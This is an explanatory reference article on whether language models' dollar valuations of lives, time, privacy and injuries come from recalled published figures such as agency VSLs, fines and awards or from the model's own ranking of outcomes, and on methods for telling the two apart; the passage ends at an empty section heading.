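# Recalled reference prices in language models' dollar valuations

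## How a dollar value is obtained from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers train it to predict how each passage continues in a vast collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. People now ask these models what things are worth in money, such as how much a household should pay for cleaner rivers, what an hour in traffic costs a commuter, or what sum would make up for a leaked medical file. Economists have asked people similar questions for decades. Some researchers ask models because it is cheaper than running a survey, and others because they want to know what a model would choose if it were allowed to decide.

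For example, a model asked what it is worth to cut a person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 might answer $142. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled a published figure or weighed the outcomes. It may have used the figure in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which sets out how analysts at the US Department of Transportation should price the deaths that a safer road would prevent. The guidance now gives $14.2 million per death, and dividing that by 100,000 gives $142. Or the model may have weighed a slightly smaller chance of death against the other things money could buy, and found that the two balance at $142.

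A reference price is a published sum attached to a good or a harm, such as an agency's figure, a fine, a court award or a shop price. Recall means producing a sum because that sum, or one close to it, appeared in the training text. The second reading requires a value ordering, which is a stable ranking of outcomes from better to worse that the model's choices follow. A model could have a value ordering and still recall its dollar figures from a government website.

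### The value of a statistical life

The $14.2 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL). The example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, is a group of 100,000 people who would each pay something to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If all of them get that reduction, the group can expect one fewer death. If they would pay an average of $100 each, the total is $10 million, which is the VSL. With an average of $142, the VSL is $14.2 million.

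The same sum works as a division:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

In this version, the value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't depend on the size of the group, because it is a price per unit of risk, like a price per kilo. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and would each pay $900 to eliminate it, for a total of $9 million.

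As EPA points out, the value of a statistical life does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed renaming it "value of mortality risk reduction" and using a smaller unit, the dollar value of a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In that unit the transport figure is $14.20, which sounds less like the price of a human being. The unit price also holds only for small risks. Applied to a 1-in-2 chance of death, it would imply that one person would pay $7.1 million, and very few people have that much money.

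The VSL is therefore easy to reuse. A model that has memorized it can calculate a dollar value for any small risk with a single division.

### Three ways to get a price

The simplest method is to ask an open-ended question about the amount. Researchers usually want to measure willingness to pay (WTP), the most that a person, or a model advising or standing in for one, would pay for a good. Some models decline to price a life or a right, which leaves no number to analyse. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT models about consumer goods and at first received short essays or a range of prices. When they requested an amount "in dollars", the model gave only round figures, and when they requested dollars and cents, its answers included cents.

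Their larger worry, which seems reasonable, was that the answers might reflect listed prices. The most a shopper would pay for a laptop is a different quantity from its listed price, but only listed prices appear all over the internet. The answer to an open-ended question is the same kind of number as the listed prices that fill the training text. Brand and colleagues therefore concentrated on product features, such as fluoride in toothpaste, whose separate value shops and reviewers rarely state.

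A referendum question states a dollar amount and asks the model to vote yes or no. Economists often prefer this format when surveying people, because voting on a tax is familiar, while most people have never had to put a dollar value on a clean river. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, told models that they were advising a four-person household with a stated income, described an improvement in water quality, and asked for a vote on it at ten levels of annual tax from $20 to $3,000. They asked each question ten times. Repetition is necessary because a model usually picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, so the share of yes votes is more informative than a single vote.

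From those shares a price follows. The simple rule takes the first tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes. A smoother one fits a curve, called a logit, to the votes:

Chance of a yes at tax t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α − βt))

α measures how attractive the policy is when it costs nothing, and β measures how much each extra dollar of tax reduces that appeal. The chance of a yes vote is one half where α equals βt, so the median WTP is α/β. With invented values of 2 for α and 0.01 for β, the model votes yes 73 per cent of the time at $100, half the time at $200 and 27 per cent of the time at $300, so its median WTP is $200. If most votes are still yes at the highest tax, the researcher learns only that the median WTP is above that amount. If the share of yes votes does not fall as the tax rises, the votes do not yield a WTP.

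The third method infers dollar values from the model's choices instead of asking for them directly. The researcher has the model choose repeatedly among options that differ in both price and quality, then works out which prices would explain the choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) built 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, cancellation terms, nightly price and a few extras. The model had to book one room from each pair for a user, answering only A or B. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o stand in for a driver and rank thirteen routes that differed in travel time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road.

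A price computed in this way is an implied valuation. The calculation gives every option a score. Each attribute has a coefficient, a number for how much it adds to the score or takes away, and the option with the higher score is the likelier choice. A computer searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the choices the model made. Then:

Implied valuation = −(coefficient on the attribute) ÷ (coefficient on price)

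Suppose a sea view has a coefficient of 0.6 and each dollar of price has a coefficient of −0.02. The view is then worth 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = $30. If the room with the view costs $30 more than the room without it, the view adds 0.6 and the extra price subtracts 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, so the model should pick each room about half the time. It should pick the view slightly more than half the time at a $20 premium and slightly less than half the time at $40. The price coefficient is normally negative, so its sign is reversed before dividing; otherwise, a pleasant view would have a negative value.

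In a March 2023 trial by Brand and colleagues, using a model OpenAI has since replaced, fluoride had a coefficient of 1.647 and a dollar of price had a coefficient of −0.484, so fluoride was worth $3.40 a tube. The same calculation works for time. If a minute saved has a coefficient of 0.1 and a dollar of price has a coefficient of −0.2 (invented figures again), a minute is worth 50 cents and an hour is worth $30.

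The dollar value is very sensitive to the denominator, the coefficient on price. Had that coefficient been −0.002 rather than −0.02, the view would have been worth $300 instead of $30. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the standard error of the ratio, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is undefined, because the estimate never rules out a true price coefficient of practically zero. They propose writing the coefficient in a form that forces it to have the correct sign. Language models sometimes have more basic problems. Reusens and colleagues tried several small models and dropped them, partly because some of the fitted coefficients implied a preference for higher prices, and partly because the models tended to pick whichever room came first. If a model always picks the first room, its choices can't be used to calculate a dollar value for the view.

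Indirect formats make recall harder to carry out and harder to detect. The third method rules out the most obvious kind, since the model never states the value of a view and so cannot repeat a remembered one. But suppose the training text has taught a model that rooms with a sea view cost about $30 more. If the model takes the view whenever the premium is lower than that and refuses it otherwise, the researcher will compute $30. Similarly, a model that remembers a figure for clean water can vote yes below that figure and no above it.

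The wording of the question also determines whose valuation the model should give. Alexander and Kling cast it as an adviser, Brand and colleagues as a randomly selected customer who is shopping, and Yan and colleagues as a traveller with a given wage, age, sex and education. Whether recall is a problem depends on the role. Someone who uses a model to predict what shoppers will pay hopes it has absorbed what shoppers wrote, and would welcome a sum that matches human behaviour, whatever its origin. The origin becomes a problem when someone wants to treat the sum as the model's own valuation.

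### Ranking and magnitude

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. From many such choices, the researchers computed utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the model prefers. Larger models' choices were highly consistent. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and yet C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested.

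A model's choices between outcomes are good evidence of how it ranks them, but a ranking contains no dollar values. As Mazeika and colleagues note, a set of preferences fixes utilities only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order. If a model prefers saving a life to saving a leg, and saving a leg to saving a wristwatch, then utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences correctly, and so do 14,200,000, 90,000 and 50. How often the model chooses one outcome over another also gives some information about the gaps between them, but it doesn't give a price unless the comparisons include money.

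Adding sums of money to the list yields prices, since the price of a good is the sum that ranks level with it. But a remembered figure could determine where that sum ranks. A model might rank harms by a consistent standard of its own and take the exchange rate between harms and dollars from an agency's published figure. If the agency had published half that amount, and the model had halved all its prices to match, only its choices between harms and cash would have changed, not its choices between one harm and another.

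People's valuations can also be sensible relative to one another when their overall level is arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran six experiments in which an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced the first price people put on a product or an experience. Their later prices were sensible relative to the first, with better or larger things priced higher. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students whose social security numbers were in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those with numbers in the top fifth priced it at $27.91. The government assigns these numbers without regard to taste in wine, so a difference in taste cannot explain the gap. A reference price could influence a language model's valuations in the same way, though a published figure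 is usually relevant and often well researched.

So orderly prices are weaker evidence than they look. If a model's prices rise with quality and fall with distance, its answers are consistent, and Alexander and Kling claim no more than that. They add that a model could pass their tests by applying a learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of household income with a discount for distance. Applying such a rule isn't recalling a particular sum, but it isn't clearly weighing the case at hand either.

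Reading these sums as the model's values can be misleading. Suppose one model answers the opening question with $142 and another with $74. A model would get $74 by dividing an older EPA figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, by 100,000. The two models might rank every outcome identically and differ only in which agency's figure they recalled, so the gap doesn't show that the first cares nearly twice as much about human life. The limits of a figure's original use also still apply when a model recalls it. The VSL prices small risks spread over many people, so a model that applies it to one identified patient misuses the figure, and its answer is poor evidence of how it would rank that patient's survival against anything else.

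A recalled sum can still be a good answer. An analyst at the Department of Transportation who asks the opening question probably wants $142, and an answer based on the model's own preferences would serve the analyst badly. Recall can also leave room for judgement. If a model can recall several published figures, it still has to choose one, and that choice may follow a value ordering even when the figure itself does not.

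## The published prices a model could repeat

US agencies alone have published dozens of values for one death averted. Other governments have their own, and legislatures, courts, regulators and data brokers also put sums on deaths, injuries and leaked records. Some of these figures would be easy to recognise in a model's answer. Others are round numbers, or are so close to other published figures that a match would be only weak evidence of recall.

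### Official values of a life

The US Department of Transportation has kept the same method since 2013. It starts from a value of $9.1 million for 2012, which rests on studies of the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs, and adjusts it for inflation and for growth in real incomes. DOT lists the results by base year, the year whose prices and incomes the figure reflects:

| Base year | VSL ($ million) | Base year | VSL ($ million) |
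|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9.1 | 2019 | 10.9 |
| 2013 | 9.2 | 2020 | 11.6 |
| 2014 | 9.4 | 2021 | 11.8 |
| 2015 | 9.6 | 2022 | 12.5 |
| 2016 | 9.9 | 2023 | 13.2 |
| 2017 | 10.2 | 2024 | 13.7 |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 2025 | 14.2 |

Each entry is a vintage, one edition of a figure that its publisher revises over time. An answer of exactly $11.6 million matches the 2020 vintage, and if the model added "in 2020 dollars" there would be little doubt about the source. A near match is much weaker evidence of recall, because neighbouring vintages are never more than $0.7 million apart. Any answer between $9.1 million and $14.2 million, even one from a model that has never seen the series, is therefore within $0.35 million of a vintage.

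The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gets nearly the same value from a different set of studies. It starts from a literature review that supported values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013, with a central value of $9.0 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) raises these by about 55 per cent for inflation and income growth up to 2025. After one more year of income growth, the central value for a death averted in 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The central value is projected to reach $15.6 million in 2035. The previous edition (HHS, 2025) gave $13.6 million, and the one before that gave $13.1 million. A model's answer of about $14 million could therefore come from either department.

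EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, but the figure is based on studies published between 1974 and 1991. The agency fitted a curve to 26 estimates from those studies, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, and took the curve's mean. Twenty-one of the estimates come from comparing wages with the risk of dying at work, and the other five come from surveys that asked people what they would pay. EPA concedes that the studies "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income", but it has not yet settled on a replacement.

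Several different published figures come from the same 26 estimates. The central value was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which also allowed for income growth, put it at $11.0 million in 2022 dollars. Futurism's *You Get Nothing*, which cites the magazine *Fortune*, gives about $11.7 million. If a model gives $7.4 million for a decision someone faces today, it is probably repeating the official figure without updating it as instructed. That mistake is easy to make because EPA's web page still shows $7.4 million, with the base year in brackets.

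The agencies' values per statistical life are similar when they use the same base year. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) lists them in 2022 dollars as $11.0 million for EPA, $12.5 million for the Department of Transportation and $12.3 million for HHS. Most of the gap between EPA's $7.4 million and the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million therefore comes from inflation and rising incomes.

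Australia's official figure is much lower. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends A$5.9 million in 2025 dollars, and an Australian dollar buys less than an American one. Abelson (2024), in *The value of life revisited*, says the government adopted A$3.5 million in 2008, on Abelson's recommendation, and had raised it to A$5.4 million by 2023. Viscusi, in *Pricing Lives*, adjusted American wage studies for Australian incomes and got A$10.0 million, over double the official value at the time. So a model could find two respectable figures this far apart even for one country and one definition. If it answers an Australian user with $14.2 million, it has probably recalled the wrong country's figure.

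### Two American reversals

In April 2024, CPSC adopted the HHS value for an adult's life, then $13.0 million, and doubled it to $26.0 million for a child's. The commission regulates products such as window blinds, magnets and chests of drawers, and many of the deaths it tries to prevent are children's. CPSC based the multiplier on five publications, mostly about what parents would pay to reduce risks to their children and to themselves. Their ratios of child to adult values ranged from 1.2 to 2.9, and CPSC took the rough midpoint.

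The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives four reasons:

- Other federal agencies use one value for all ages.
- The evidence was thin. It came from a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida, which asked about deaths from illness and not about dangerous products.
- The value of a person's life would have halved on their eighteenth birthday.
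- Companies would have found it easier to challenge in court any rule that relied on the doubled value.

The complaint about evidence is partly justified, because even a co-author of the review behind the doubling had told the commission that the ratio was uncertain. But that uncertainty doesn't make 1 the best guess. The ratio was above 1 in all five publications, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

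For 22 months, a US agency had an official price of $26 million for a child's statistical life. The number would be easy to recognize in a model's answer because no other agency's central estimate is close to it. A model trained on text from before the withdrawal could present it as current. An answer that doubles the model's own figure for an adult is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the 2024 rule or the survey results behind it, or it may rank a child's survival above an adult's.

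EPA made its change a month before CPSC's withdrawal, and the press often described it wrongly. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January 2026, when the agency released an analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines. In that analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (soot and other specks small enough to reach deep into the lungs), but would still count the tons emitted. EPA argued that past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", above all when analysts multiplied tons of pollution by an average dollar benefit per ton, which is the same whether the ton is released beside a city or in a desert.

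Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. They also point out that the turbine analysis still gives dollar figures for industry's costs, with only a few lines on how uncertain those are. This seems hard to answer, because if uncertainty is a reason to leave out the benefits, it is also a reason to leave out the costs. Jeff Holmstead, a former senior EPA air official, doubts that the change will matter much in practice. He told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*) that the dollar benefits had mostly served to win public and political support for rules.

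EPA did not change its VSL. Its web page, updated two weeks after the turbine analysis, still recommends the old figure for any analysis that puts a dollar value on lower mortality risk. But Futurism told readers that the administration now valued a life at zero. An EPA spokesperson told Axios that "not monetizing" does not mean "not valuing". The agency plans to resume monetizing once its models are good enough, but it has given no date. A language model trained on the news coverage could wrongly repeat zero as EPA's price of a life.

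Official values also appear in training text as part of larger totals. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it projected in a press release that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, which works out to $10.2 million per death. This figure only approximates a VSL because the total also includes illnesses and lost workdays, but avoided deaths account for most of the dollar value in these analyses. A model could learn the approximate price of a life from many such press releases, even if its training text included no guidance documents.

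### A year of life and an hour of time

Some policies extend lives by months or years, and agencies price these with a value per life-year. HHS calculates it from the VSL. The average person in the studies behind its VSL is 40 and can expect 40.7 more years. HHS discounts those years, which means that it counts later ones for less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year they add up to 23.1, and so:

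Value of a life-year = VSL ÷ discounted remaining years = $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $610,000

Kearsley works from unrounded numbers and gives $611,000. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the remaining years add up to only 13.7, and the value of each rises to $1,030,000 because the same VSL is spread over fewer discounted years. A model that answers $611,000 has almost certainly recalled the figure, because calculating it requires a particular VSL, life table and discount rate.

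EPA recommends against the division because it assumes that each year is worth the same at every age, which some studies contradict. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, avoided the assumption by surveying about 1,000 Americans on what they would pay for changes in risk that would lengthen their lives by 7 to 28 days on average. The answers implied about $500,000 per life-year, fairly close to what the division gives. This supports the official method but makes recall harder to detect, because a model that had somehow worked out what Americans would pay could land near the official figure without having seen it.

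Australia's life-year value is A$253,000. Britain mostly uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year of serious illness as less. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, uses £70,000 per QALY in 2020-21 prices, according to a Treasury minister's answer to a written parliamentary question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund, was using £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE's range is a spending limit for a health service that has to stay within its budget, while the Green Book value is supposed to reflect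 what society would pay for the health gained. For comparison, HHS uses $726,000 per QALY at the 3 per cent discount rate.

There are also official prices for an hour of someone's time, which depend on whose hour it is and what they are doing with it. For an unpaid hour, such as one spent filling in a benefits form, Kearsley takes the median US wage of $24.43, removes about 17 per cent for tax and gets $20.27 (the 2025 edition gave $19.75). For an hour at work, HHS doubles the pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads, so the same document prices an hour of a lawyer's time at $149.16.

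The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of an hour of travel time as a percentage of hourly income. The percentage varies with the purpose, distance and mode of the trip, and is 50 per cent for local personal travel. A model that can recall this rule can calculate a value of $19 for a commuter who earns $38 an hour, even if no document contains that figure. A researcher could not then trace the answer by searching the training text for $19.

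### Fines for mishandling personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser violations, the cap is €10 million or 2 per cent. Within those limits, regulators consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional. The fine must also be large enough to deter. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly over transfers to China. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion.

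A model asked what one person's privacy is worth is unlikely to answer with a €1.2 billion fine. It would first have to divide the fine by the number of people affected, and the results vary widely. In October 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million for a breach that affected about 430,000 people, or about £47 each. Two weeks later it fined the hotel chain Marriott £18.4 million for a breach of an estimated 339 million guest records, or about 5 pence a record. These amounts differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, but the office was setting penalties for two companies, not valuing each person's privacy. It had originally proposed to fine British Airways £183 million, about £427 a person, and a model could have learned that figure too, even though the airline never paid it.

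Laws that set a sum per person are more likely sources, since they require no division. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act allows $1,000 for a negligent violation, such as collecting someone's fingerprints without written consent, and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. California allowed consumers $100 to $750 each when a company's poor security led to a data breach, and in January 2025 adjusted the range for inflation to between $107 and $799. An answer of $799 would be a fairly clear sign of recall, but $1,000 could also be a guess, because people and models both default to round numbers when they have no better basis for an answer.

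### Awards for grief and injury

Courts can calculate lost wages from payslips, but they have no such records for grief and pain, so some legal systems fix the sum in advance. In England and Wales, certain close relatives of a person killed through someone else's fault can claim bereavement damages, a single amount that is the same for every death. An order raised it from £12,980 to £15,120 in May 2020. Victims of violent crime in Great Britain can claim from a government scheme whose 2012 tariff sets a sum for each listed injury, from £1,000 to £250,000. For other injuries, judges consult published guidelines that sort past awards into ranges by body part and severity.

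American juries have more freedom, though some states limit it. In 1975, California capped pain-and-suffering damages in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, and the legislature did not change the cap for 47 years, while prices rose several times over. A 2022 law replaced it with separate caps that rise every year. In 2026 they are $470,000 for an injury and $650,000 for a death.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a compensation fund for the victims and their families. For non-financial losses, the fund presumed $250,000 for each person killed, plus $100,000 each for a spouse and every dependant. Congress also required the fund to count lost earnings, so the totals varied widely, from $250,000 to $7.1 million per death, with an average of about $2.1 million.

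These sums are far below a VSL. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is 57 times the fund's $250,000, but the two figures measure different things. A VSL reflects what people would pay beforehand to make a death slightly less likely. An award goes to the survivors after a death, when money can no longer prevent it and the person who valued that life most can't receive it. A model that answers $250,000 when someone asks how much to spend on preventing a death is giving the wrong kind of price. It would also be hard to tell which published price the answer came from, since 250,000 appears in the California cap, the September 11 fund and, in pounds, at the top of the British tariff, whereas £15,120 appears in only one of these sources.

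### What brokers charge and what privacy is worth

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, usually without any contact with the people it describes. They seldom advertise prices, so researchers have posed as customers or bought data to learn them. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman and colleagues bought records on named members of the armed forces for as little as 12 cents each. Brokers offered the researchers information about health, finances and religion. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) was quoted prices from $275 for 5,000 aggregated mental-health records, about 5 cents each, to $75,000 or more for a year's access to a database.

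*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a survey of Americans in which the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, while the median amount wanted for giving up the same privacy was $80 a month. Surveys commonly find that people want more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it, but a factor of 16 is large. A model recalling people's own valuations of privacy could therefore repeat either of two very different numbers.

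Personal data ends up with at least seven published prices:

| Published price | What it is attached to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | A record on a named US service member | What a buyer pays for one copy |
| 5 pence | A guest record in the Marriott breach | A penalty on the company, divided by the number of records |
| £47 | A person affected by the British Airways breach | A penalty on the company, divided by the number of people |
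| $107 to $799 | A Californian whose data leaked through poor security | Damages under the statute, without proof of financial loss |
| $125 | A person affected by the Equifax breach | A settlement's advertised cash payment |
| $5 a month | The median survey respondent's data | WTP to keep it private |
| $80 a month | The median survey respondent's data | The payment wanted for giving it up |

The $125 comes from the 2019 settlement over a breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax that exposed data on about 147 million people. News reports told readers how to claim $125 if they already had credit monitoring. The settlement set aside only $31 million for those payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full, and the FTC soon warned that claimants would receive far less. But the advertised $125 spread across the internet, so it is the figure a model is most likely to have memorized.

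A broker can charge 12 cents because copying a record costs almost nothing and the same record can be sold again. The price doesn't include any harm to the person the record describes, because that person isn't a party to the sale. The fine on Marriott depended on the company's conduct and finances, and would have been higher per record if the hackers had reached fewer records. Of the seven prices, only the two from surveys come from asking people what privacy is worth to them. A model that values a leaked medical file at 12 cents or $125 may have recalled a published price correctly without answering the question, because it hasn't compared the leak with anything the patient would give up to prevent it.

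## What recall and valuation each predict, and how to tell them apart

A model that prices a 1-in-100,000 cut in someone's risk of death at $142 could have got there in three ways.

The model could have repeated the $142 from a document in its training text that gives this figure as the price of that risk reduction.

The model could have applied a learned rule. If it recalls a value of $14.2 million per death and the convention of valuing small risks in proportion, it can calculate $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, even if no document contains that figure. Some rules don't involve a recalled sum, such as valuing an hour of travel at half of hourly income, or cleaner water at a fixed share of household income.

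The model could instead have priced the good by ranking outcomes, including sums of money. In that case, $142 is the sum it ranks equal to the risk reduction.

All three give the same answer to the opening question, but they predict different answers once the question changes:

| Change to the question | Quoting a figure | Applying a learned rule | Pricing from a value ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
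| The risk reduction doubles | The price doubles only if the text also gives a price for the larger reduction | The price exactly doubles under a unit price | The price rises, though not necessarily to double |
| The household's income doubles | No change | No change under a unit price; exactly double under a share of income | The price rises by an amount that depends on what else the money could buy |
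| The good has no published price | No answer, or a figure borrowed from a similar good | An answer only if the rule covers the good | A price in line with the good's rank |
| The official figure is half as large | The price halves if the model accepts the new figure | The price halves under a unit price if the model accepts the new figure | Little or no change |

A model might use different processes for different outcomes. For example, it might recall a figure for a death, apply a rule to an hour in traffic, and fall back on its ranking for a ruined holiday.

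Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, draw a related distinction between two economics students. The bad student has memorised that both players betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer whenever the game comes up in an exam. The better student has memorised what a Nash equilibrium is, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by switching alone, and can find one in a game with different payoffs. Only the bad student's memorisation is "shallow", meaning that it fails when the problem changes. Horton and colleagues think that language models often resemble the better student, and that memorisation isn't a fault in itself.

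That view is reasonable for their purpose of using models as stand-ins for people, but it doesn't tell us where a price comes from. The better student, asked about road safety, would multiply the official VSL by the change in risk, and so would still be using somebody else's valuation, though competently. The distinction therefore separates quoting from applying a rule, but it doesn't tell us whether a model that generalises well is applying a rule or using its own ordering.

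*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that quoting a rule and applying it draw on different training text. The study estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the maths problems it almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the sample. The documents that influenced the maths answers often demonstrated the method, for example with code that computes a slope. Dividing $14.2 million by 100,000 is a maths problem of this kind, although the study did not look at valuations.

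### Why orderly prices do not settle the matter

The usual check on a stated price is the scope test, which asks whether more of a good gets at least as high a price as less of it. A model with nothing but a remembered VSL passes:

$14.2 million × 1/100,000 = $142

$14.2 million × 2/100,000 = $284

The model multiplies a unit price by the size of the reduction, so the price rises in exact proportion. The result looks like sound valuation, because for risks this small a careful person's answer would also roughly double. This method works for anything that comes in units, including hours of delay and leaked records, and a model using it will pass a scope test every time as long as it can do arithmetic.

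Testing how the price changes with income is a little more useful. A fixed unit price doesn't change with income, while a share-of-income rule makes the price rise in proportion to it. Either pattern is some reason to suspect a rule, but it is well short of proof, because someone with a good value ordering might also spend a constant share of income on clean water.

Ariely and colleagues argue that orderly responses of this kind are "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of underlying values. They credit this point to the economist Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that shoppers choosing at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good as its price rose.

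Questions about very large quantities can sometimes reveal that a model is multiplying a recalled unit price. If a model's answer is that an ordinary household should pay $7.1 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk of death, the model is scaling a unit price mechanically. A model that stops scaling at that point may still be relying on recall, because its training data may have included the rule that the VSL applies only to small risks.

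### When the model could not have seen the figure

An obvious remedy is to test the model on prices it can't have read. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out what this requires when a researcher uses a model to predict something and then measures how accurate it was. Their condition is "no training leakage". For each text in the researcher's sample, one can write:

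Leakage = P(text in training data, given that the researcher chose it) ÷ P(text in training data) − 1

Suppose developers trained a model on 60 per cent of all relevant texts, but on 90 per cent of the famous ones that researchers like to study. Leakage for a famous text is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. If the model also does better on texts it was trained on, its measured accuracy will overstate its accuracy on other texts. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a study leaves out a cause related to both of the things it compares. Here the omitted variable is whether the model was trained on the text. A researcher who checks a model's prices against a well-known published survey faces the same problem.

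They describe several ways to meet the condition:

- Use a model whose weights (the numbers that training fixes) are public and no longer change, and test it only on documents published after those weights.
- Use confidential documents that never entered any public collection.
- Draw a random sample from a known collection, so that the choice of texts carries no information about what the developers used.
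- Study a complete collection, such as every bill from a given period, and draw conclusions only about that collection.

The last two solve Ludwig and colleagues' problem but not the problem of recalled prices. A random sample of published prices gives an unbiased estimate of how closely the model matches the whole collection, but memory may account for all of the match. Only prices that are confidential or were published after the model's training data was collected can rule out recall. Even then, it is hard to confirm that a closed model hasn't seen them, because developers rarely disclose the training data and may update a model without notice.

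A figure that was absent from a model's training text could still come from a learned rule. For example, a model whose training text ended with the Department of Transportation's 2024 value of $13.7 million could add half a million for inflation and income growth and arrive at the 2025 value of $14.2 million without having read it.

### A regression with both explanations in it

A researcher can put the competing explanations into one equation. The version below is this reference's own illustration and not a published method:

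log(price of good i) = a + b × (rank score of good i) + c × log(reference price of good i) + error

The price is the model's dollar answer. The rank score comes from choices that involve no money, such as choices between a broken leg and a leaked medical file, and is higher for outcomes the model gives more weight in those choices. Logarithms keep a few million-dollar goods from outweighing the rest and make c easy to interpret. When one good's reference price is ten times another's, the model's price for it is also ten times as high if c is 1, and about three times as high if c is 0.5.

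With b near 0 and c near 1, the model's prices follow the published figures, and its own ranking adds nothing. If a is also near 0, the prices equal the published figures. If instead b is clearly above 0 and c is near 0, two goods that the model ranks equally get the same price, however far apart their published prices are. No particular value of b is expected, because the units of the rank score are arbitrary. When b and c are both well above 0, the model may be mixing the two sources for every good, or recalling some prices and working out others.

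For unit-price scaling, the reference price has to be the unit price times the quantity. The equation cannot capture a share-of-income rule unless the researcher varies income and adds it as a third predictor.

Measurement error can make recall look stronger or weaker than it is. If the rank score is noisy, b will be too small and c too large, because published prices carry some of the same information as the rank score. If the researcher enters $14.2 million but the model recalls $7.4 million, c will be too small, so it helps to enter the figure the model reports when asked. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) takes a similar approach to currency forecasts, using a portfolio built purely from the model's recall of past currency returns as a benchmark for its actual forecasts.

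The closest published work to the equation is probably the test in Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). The paper treats a model's stock forecast as a sound expectation plus a memory term, whose size depends on how strongly the model remembers that company and date and on how much that memory affects its forecasts. The test regresses the actual outcome on the forecast, the strength of memory, and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means the forecasts predict better where memory is stronger, which is evidence of contamination. The test doesn't carry over directly to dollar valuations because they have no later outcome to check against, so the ranking has to take the outcome's place.

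### Published prices partly come from preferences

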